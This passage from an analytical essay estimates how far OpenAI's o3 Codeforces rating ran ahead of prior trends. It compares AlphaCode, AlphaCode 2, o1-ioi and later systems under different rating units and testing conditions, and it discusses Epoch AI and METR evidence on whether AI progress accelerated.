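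Selection complicates the last step too, because only o3's rating is known to involve ranking a large pool of programs. If we instead use the rating of about 2500 that corresponds to ten randomly picked programs, o3 is still 4.2 years ahead of the general trend, so most of its lead came from the model itself.

### Why GPT-4o is a misleading starting point

The rise to o3 looks most dramatic when measured from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was rated 808, and seven months later o3 was rated 2724, which is 1,916 points higher. This comparison fairly describes the progress of OpenAI's general models, but it exaggerates the change in what the best AI system could do.

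In May 2024, GPT-4o's rating was below AlphaCode's, and AlphaCode 2 had been well ahead of both for five months. If AlphaCode 2's true rating was 1650, then 842 of the 1,916 points between GPT-4o and o3 brought general models up to the level of an existing specialised system, and the other 1,074 took them beyond it. Catching up accounts for 35% of the rise under the lowest estimate of AlphaCode 2's rating and 57% under the highest.

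AI Impacts generally records the best known result at each date, which would exclude GPT-4o because it set no record. A series that ran from AlphaCode to GPT-4o would show ratings falling before o3, so it could not give a sensible trend.

There is still a case for using the general series. Google DeepMind said that AlphaCode 2 was too costly to operate at scale, so its rating was of little practical use to someone who wanted help with a hard problem in early 2024. The rise from GPT-4o to o3 also gives some indication of how quickly a new training method can change a general model. But the 1,916 points are measured from GPT-4o, which belongs to the general series, so not all of them represent a jump in the best AI performance.

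### o1-ioi between AlphaCode 2 and o3

The gap between AlphaCode 2 and o3 also looks large because the series includes no system between them. OpenAI's o1-ioi, from September 2024, belongs there, and the complete system had a rating of 2214.

If we again assume a rating of 1650 for AlphaCode 2, o1-ioi was 564 points better, which equals 2.5 years of progress at 225 points a year. It came nine months after AlphaCode 2, so it was 1.8 years ahead of the trend.

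The trend before o3 has three data points. Under AI Impacts' rule, one fast step isn't enough to start a new trend, so the rate is still the average since AlphaCode. Ratings rose from 1238 to 2214 in 31 months, a gain of 976 points, or 378 a year. o3 added another 510 points in three months. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.35 years, so o3 was 1.1 years ahead of the trend.

| AlphaCode 2's assumed rating | Years o1-ioi was ahead | Years o3 was then ahead |
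|---|---|---|
| 1478 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 1650 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1900 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Including o1-ioi splits the single jump of 3.8 years into two, of 1.8 and 1.1 years. These add up to less than 3.8 because o1-ioi raised the average rate used to convert o3's gain into years. If the rate had stayed at 225 points a year, o3's step would have been 2.0 years and the total would still be 3.8.

The result for o3 is the same in every row because AI Impacts' rule uses only the first and last points before the jump, and AlphaCode 2 is now neither. The figure of 1.1 years is therefore the only one here that doesn't depend on a guess about AlphaCode 2. It does depend on treating o1-ioi as a separate step, and OpenAI could have divided the rise further by rating more of the versions it trained along the way. The best system improved by 1,074 points in a year however many results lie in between, but the intermediate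 point shows that no single release was responsible for the whole rise.

OpenAI published the olympiad system's 2214 rating only in February 2025, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, after it had announced o3. In September 2024 the public saw a lower rating of 1807, which the system earned without the selection strategy. That figure appears in a passage of OpenAI's announcement that sberens, a Codeforces user, posted at the time.

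Extending the trend from AlphaCode 2 at 225 points a year gives a rating of about 1819 for September 2024, only 12 points above the published 1807. With 1807 included in the series, the average rate since AlphaCode is 220 points a year, and o3 is 3.9 years ahead of the trend. Someone following the announcements would have seen normal progress in September and a big jump in December.

The 2214 is nevertheless the better figure for measuring progress, because it includes selection, as the ratings of AlphaCode and o3 do.

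### Lower ratings for o3 and errors in the early ones

OpenAI calculated o3's rating itself. OpenAI's rating for o4-mini was about 400 points higher than LiveCodeBench Pro's, even when LiveCodeBench Pro gave the model ten attempts at each problem. Lowering o3's rating by 400 points, to 2324, is therefore a severe but defensible test.

| Series | Years ahead at 2724 | Years ahead at 2324 |
|---|---|---|
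| AlphaCode 2 at 1478 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1650 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| AlphaCode 2 at 1900 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| General models | 4.8 | 3.7 |

o3 remains ahead in every row, though with AlphaCode 2 at 1900 the lead is only about two months. In the series with o1-ioi, the lead shrinks to about two weeks, since a rating of 2324 is only 110 points above 2214 and the trend predicted a gain of 94. But that comparison is unfair to o3. If OpenAI's method inflated its rating, it probably inflated o1-ioi's as well.

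Errors in the early ratings can change the estimate as much, because they alter the yearly rate by which the later gain is divided. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 comes from a replay of ten contests. If its results varied as much between contests as those of the models in CodeElo, the rating's standard error is about 150 points. With AlphaCode one standard error higher, at 1388, and AlphaCode 2 at 1650, the earlier pace is only 143 points a year and o3 is 6.5 years ahead. With AlphaCode one standard error lower, at 1088, the pace is 307 points a year and the lead is 2.5 years.

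So a 150-point error in the 2022 rating can shift the answer more than a 400-point error in the 2024 rating. Retesting the two AlphaCode systems by OpenAI's method would help more than better measurements of o3, but Google DeepMind would have to run the test.

### Whether rating points are a fair unit

All these results treat a gain of 100 rating points as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* shows that the choice of unit can matter a lot when the earlier trend is short. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label pictures, with an error rate of 16.4%. The lowest error rate in each of the previous two years was at least 25%.

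As with o3, there was hardly any earlier data to compare AlexNet's jump with, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. The jump equaled three years of earlier progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. AI Impacts preferred the last two measures because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

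The choice of unit can change the number of years far more for o3. The table uses a rating of 1650 for AlphaCode 2. The first two percentiles come from CodeElo's table of human ratings, and o3's percentile of 99.8 comes from OpenAI.

| Unit | AlphaCode | AlphaCode 2 | o3 | Years o3 was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 1238 | 1650 | 2724 | 3.8 |
| Odds of finishing above a person rated 1238 | 1 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 | about 5,200 to 1 | about 980 |
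| Percentile among users | 61 | 92 | 99.8 | −0.5 |
| Share of users ahead, counted in halvings | 39% | 8% | 0.2% | 3.3 |

The 980-year figure assumes that the odds grow by a fixed amount each year. They improved by 5.3 a year from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2, and at that pace they would take about a millennium to reach 5,200. But a better system normally multiplies the odds instead of adding to them, and multiplying the odds by a fixed factor each year is equivalent to adding a fixed number of rating points. If the odds grow by a fixed factor, the lead is again 3.8 years.

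Percentiles give the opposite answer, that o3 was half a year behind schedule. AlphaCode 2 passed another 31% of users in under two years, and o3 could pass at most the remaining 8%. But continuing at AlphaCode 2's rate would have required reaching the 109th percentile by December 2024, which is impossible. Because percentiles have a ceiling, they make every late advance look small. The difficulty of problems rated 2700 suggests that progress had not slowed.

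The share of users still ahead of a system measures progress better when counted in halvings. It halved 2.3 times from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2 and 5.3 times from AlphaCode 2 to o3, which puts o3 3.3 years ahead of the earlier pace. This is close to the result in rating points, and it doesn't rely on the Elo formula to describe how a system compares with people.

An exponential trend in the rating itself would put o3 only 2.2 years ahead. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, but they make little sense for ratings because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. A rating of 2724 isn't "twice as good" as 1362, and adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change the growth rate without changing any contest result.

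Problem difficulty is the most interesting alternative because it measures what a system can solve rather than whom it beats. raoxj argued in December 2024 that the rise from about 1900 for o1 to 2700 for o3 was closer to 400 points, half as much, when measured by the difficulty of problems a model could solve with certainty. A model that submits instantly can perform at 1900 in a Division 2 round while reliably solving only problems rated around 1400. If raoxj's estimate is right, o3's advance was much smaller than the ratings suggested.

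This depends on the speed bonus, which OpenAI didn't give o3. For the whole period since AlphaCode, the published results show no sign that the ratings exaggerate the rise. With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode solved about 70% of problems rated between 800 and 1100, and o3 solved 72% of those rated between 2500 and 2900. The midpoints of these ranges are 1,750 points apart, somewhat more than the 1,486 points between the two systems' ratings. The o3 figure comes from only 18 problems, so the difference between 1,750 and 1,486 means little.

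These results aren't enough to calculate how far ahead of trend o3 was in the difficulty of problems it could solve. That would require dividing o3's gain by the earlier rate of progress, which can't be worked out because Google DeepMind didn't break down AlphaCode 2's results by problem rating.

Progress in computer chess has also long been measured in rating points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a linear trend in Elo points for the best program on a Swedish rating list and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, about the size of o3's on the middle estimate. The chess jump stood out against otherwise very regular progress, whereas a trend drawn through AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 has too few points to show whether progress was regular.

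Part of the chess jump came from a change in the test. The list's organisers moved some programs to faster computers around the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, but the jump was smaller on other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware. Comparing the lists made it possible to separate the effect of the new program from that of the faster computers. The same comparison can't be made for AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 and o3, because no second list rated all three.

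## Whether the rate of progress changed for good

On the most plausible estimate, o3 arrived three to four years ahead of the earlier trend. Results from 2025 and 2026 help to show whether that was a one-time gain. If it was, ratings should have risen from o3's level at the old pace, whereas a lasting change in the rate of progress should have kept them rising faster than before. The rise may also have come largely from changes in how developers tested their systems, in which case it should shrink or disappear when someone tests old and new systems under the same conditions.

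### The fourteen months after o3

In February 2026, 14 months after OpenAI announced o3, Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. This was 731 points above o3's rating, a gain of about 625 points a year. The table shows what the rating would have been by the same date at three earlier rates of progress, assuming AlphaCode 2's rating was 1650.

| Rate continued after o3 | Points a year | Rating in February 2026 |
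|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2 | 225 | about 2990 |
| AlphaCode to o3 | 516 | about 3330 |
| AlphaCode 2 to o3 | 1,074 | about 3980 |
| Reported for Deep Think | about 625 | 3455 |

After o3, ratings rose more slowly than in 2024 but 2.8 times as fast as before 2024. The factor is 4.8 with the lowest estimate of AlphaCode 2's rating and 1.7 with the highest. This pattern fits a large jump in 2024 followed by faster progress than before it.

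The second row counts against a bend in these ratings. A straight line from AlphaCode to o3, extended to February 2026, comes within about 130 points of Deep Think's rating. The bend appears only when AlphaCode 2 is included, because it lies about 290 to 710 points below that line. AlphaCode 2 has no published rating, so the ratings of the best systems are weak evidence of any change in pace.

The methods also differ. Google gave Deep Think one attempt per problem and no tools, while o3 could run code and made ten submissions from a pool of 1,162 programs. For the later rate to fall to 225 points a year, Google's method would have to overrate Deep Think by about 470 points relative to o3. Gaps that large do occur. OpenAI's and LiveCodeBench Pro's ratings of o4-mini differ by 603 points, but the stricter conditions produced the lower rating. Google's stricter method may also produce lower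 ratings, since it put Gemini 3 Pro, released 11 months after the o3 announcement, at 2512, below o3. So the 625 figure probably understates the progress, unless a single Deep Think attempt used far more computation than OpenAI spent on o3.

In spring 2025, a break would have seemed the better explanation, because OpenAI's ratings for the released o3 and o4-mini (2706 and 2719) were no higher than the rating it reported in December 2024.

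### A new training method

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI describes the step from o1-ioi to o3 as a substantial leap and credits further reinforcement learning. One can infer that progress then returned to its old pace, though the paper doesn't argue this and nobody seems to have published the argument for contest ratings. The best rating rose by more than 1,000 points in about a year (using the middle estimate for AlphaCode 2) while developers were adopting a new training method. A developer can switch to that method only once, so the gain from switching shouldn't repeat.

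LiveCodeBench Pro provides the best evidence that the method mattered, because Zheng and colleagues gave every model one attempt per problem and no tools.

| Model | Released | Reasoning | Tokens per problem | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | No | 1,133 | 592 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 1,020 | 557 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 16,716 | 1442 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | 18,230 | 1777 |
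| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | 3,554 | 804 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 19,075 | 992 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 2,131 | 889 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 23,819 | 2116 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two days apart, and their ratings differ by 1,227 points. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3 and built both on the same base model, but R1's rating is 885 points higher. Ordinary progress over a few days or weeks can't explain such differences.

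Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception. With reasoning switched on, it gained only 188 points, although it wrote slightly more per problem than o3-mini. A long chain of thought evidently wasn't enough, so the gain must also depend on how the developer trains the model to use it. Anthropic may have put less weight on contest problems.

This evidence supports the idea of a large step between two kinds of model. The later results fit much less well with the other half of the argument, that the old pace then resumed.

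### Gains after the first reasoning models

The published arguments for a steepening concern AI in general, so applying them to contest ratings is again an inference. One point in favour of a steepening is that ratings rose without a single large step among OpenAI's reasoning models, from 1258 for o1-preview to 1673 for o1, 2214 for the full o1-ioi system and 2724 for o3. A steepening also requires the gains to continue, and two measures that don't use OpenAI's or Google's rating method suggest that they did.

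One measure is the share of LiveCodeBench Pro problems that a model solves with a single program. Ficek and colleagues ran several downloadable models through their own version of this test. gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, solved 66.4%, and GLM-5.2, from June 2026, solved 83.8%.

These shares can be turned into rough ratings. Zheng and colleagues give the average problem rating in their collection as 1827, with a standard deviation of 822. If problem ratings follow a bell curve, a model rated R should solve a share of about

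Φ((R − 1827) / 880)

where Φ(z) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The 880 combines the spread of the problems with the gradual slope of the Elo curve. By this formula, gpt-oss-120b performs at about 2200 and GLM-5.2 at about 2700. The gain of roughly 500 points took ten months, which is about 575 points a year.

That is close to the 625 points a year from o3 to Deep Think, but the agreement may be partly luck. If the problems that Ficek and colleagues used were only half as spread out, the rate would be about 340 a year, still above the old pace of 225. GLM-5.2 also came out later and had more chance to learn from published solutions.

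The other measure is the share of human contestants who finished ahead of the AI system at the informatics olympiad. That share fell from about 51% for o1-ioi in 2024 to 1.5% for OpenAI's entry in 2025, which is about five halvings in a year. In 2026 nobody in a field of almost 400 outscored NVIDIA's system, which amounts to at least 2.6 further halvings. Earlier, the share of Codeforces contest entrants ahead of the AI system fell from about 54% for AlphaCode to 15% for AlphaCode 2, which is only about one halving a year.

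The olympiad comparison is rough because the human contestants change each year. Still, if progress had returned to its old pace, the 2026 win would have been unlikely, and the full scores that followed in October, achieved with much less equipment, would have been even less likely.

### Changes in the tests

Zheng and colleagues doubt that high ratings reflect superior reasoning, and credit precise implementation and tools instead. The Codeforces user raoxj attributed part of o3's rating to speed. Neither claims that measurement alone explains the rise in ratings since 2022, and nobody else seems to have argued this.

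Between AlphaCode and o3, the sampling budget fell from a million programs to about a thousand, and a learned ranking replaced clustering. The test contests, the treatment of time and the rating formula also changed. Any of these changes can move a rating by hundreds of points.

Ficek and colleagues' small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, scored an average of 291 points on the 2025 olympiad problems with one program per problem. The same model scored 468 with 50 submissions per problem and feedback from the judge. This 177-point gain is larger than the 152-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 when each writes one program. Comparing one year's single-program score with another year's 50-submission score could therefore show a year of progress where there was none.

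However, most of the rise survives when the conditions match:

- From GPT-4o to o4-mini, OpenAI's own ratings rose by 1,911 points. LiveCodeBench Pro, with one attempt and no tools for either model, shows a rise of 1,524, or 80% as much.
- OpenAI rated o3 1,051 points above o1. Ranking a large pool of programs accounts for roughly 300 of them, which leaves about 750 points in three months.
- On the six olympiad problems from 2024, with 50 submissions per problem in both cases, o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi.

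Changes in testing explain between 20% and 30% of the rise in the first two cases, so they are very unlikely to explain all of the rise since GPT-4o. No matched test covers AlphaCode or AlphaCode 2, so the estimate of the earlier pace, 225 points a year, could still be badly wrong.

### Progress measured against computation

Developers increased compute very unevenly, so a rise in ratings that looks sudden over time might be smooth when plotted against compute. OpenAI reports that o1 improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, but the curves it published are for competition mathematics, not Codeforces ratings.

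Contests provide only scattered data points. Both kinds of computation increased tenfold from o1 to o3, and the rating rose by about 750 points, after subtracting the 300 for ranking. Two systems are too few to show whether the curve between them is smooth.

AlphaCode 2 gained much less from extra computation than o3 did. The four tenfold increases from 100 programs per problem to a million raised its share of solved problems by 18 percentage points. That is worth roughly 460 rating points, or about 115 per tenfold increase. The comparison favours o3, which had more training as well as more test-time compute. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a plot of rating against computation would still bend where developers switched from systems that write many programs to systems that reason at length.

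More test-time compute can greatly raise a reasoning model's rating. OpenAI's rating for gpt-oss-120b without a terminal rose from 1595 at low reasoning effort to 2463 at high effort, a gain more than half as large as the difference between AlphaCode and o3. A trend drawn through the best ratings at each date therefore depends partly on how much compute developers were willing to use on the test.

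However, models that use similar amounts of test-time compute can have very different ratings. In the LiveCodeBench Pro results, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning used nearly the same number of tokens, but their ratings were 785 points apart.

If the gains come from multiplying the amount of computation used, they will slow when that growth stops. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument about AI in general. Developers may have been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which would make the acceleration temporary.

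Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Raising that to 10% increases total training computation by only 9%, and then raising it to 100% increases the total by another 82%. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If each tenfold increase adds a similar number of rating points, the third adds much more to the total than the first two for a similar gain.

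The industry may have used up the cheap increases in reinforcement learning computation some time ago. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as its pretraining. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, its estimate is between 10% and 100%. If Popst's argument is right, progress should have slowed soon after. The 2026 contest results show no slowdown, although cheaper chips, bigger budgets or better methods may have postponed it.

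Reinforcement learning also needs problems of the right difficulty. Ficek and colleagues trained their small model on groups of 16 attempts at each problem, with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else. The model learns from a group only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance is almost 100% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 15% for one that it solves once in 100 attempts, and 1.6% for one that it solves once in 1,000. It falls in the same way for problems that the model almost always solves. As a model improves, more of the existing problems become too easy to teach it anything, and the hard ones need many more attempts.

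In one experiment, training a model to imitate solutions by a stronger DeepSeek model added 150 points to its score on the 2025 olympiad. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by only 11 points, from 280 to 291. Imitation helps weaker models catch up quickly, but it requires a stronger model to imitate.

### Epoch AI's index and METR's task lengths

Progress also sped up around 2024 in areas other than coding contests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI benchmarks on a single scale. In an analysis of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that a line with one bend fitted the top scores better than a straight line. The line bends at 8 April 2024, where its slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

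That date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and even its 90% interval ends in August. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the method required the two parts of the line to meet, so it could detect a steeper slope but not a jump. If scores jumped in September, the fitted line would have had to turn upwards earlier to reach the new level in time.

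Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this restriction. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, fitting each to the earlier results and checking how well it predicted the later ones. On three of the four measures, a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The reasoning models showed a one-time jump and also improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures.

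The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such tight conditions. This can't be the whole reason, since LiveCodeBench Pro is even stricter and shows a very large gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The analysis also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

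Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year up to June 2026, and other models by 6. The trend line for reasoning models began in September 2024 about 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead and the faster rate for the rest.

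METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reports that this horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

Part of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR had just expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and with the old collection the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The change made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off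 by a factor of 2.3.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the older METR figures to argue for a mild steepening. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically, which made progress perhaps 50% faster. Developers had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal, and yet there had been no very large jumps that year.

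Progress may have accelerated again since then. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models on the company's own index. METR thinks help from AI probably caused much of this acceleration, but cites no decisive evidence. Such help doesn't explain the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index, which Popst points out came at least 18 months before AI coding tools sped up researchers' work.

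### Why contests may have moved faster than other work

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because an automated judge can check programs by running them, and tens of thousands of old problems are available for practice. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

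OpenAI's own results show that progress was uneven even within programming. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style coding tasks without public test cases, o1 solved 63.9% on the first attempt, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-4o. On Codeforces, o1 reached the 89th percentile, up from GPT-4o's 11th. Large gains weren't confined to contests, since o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, although a computer can grade those solutions too.

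METR's tasks are also self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
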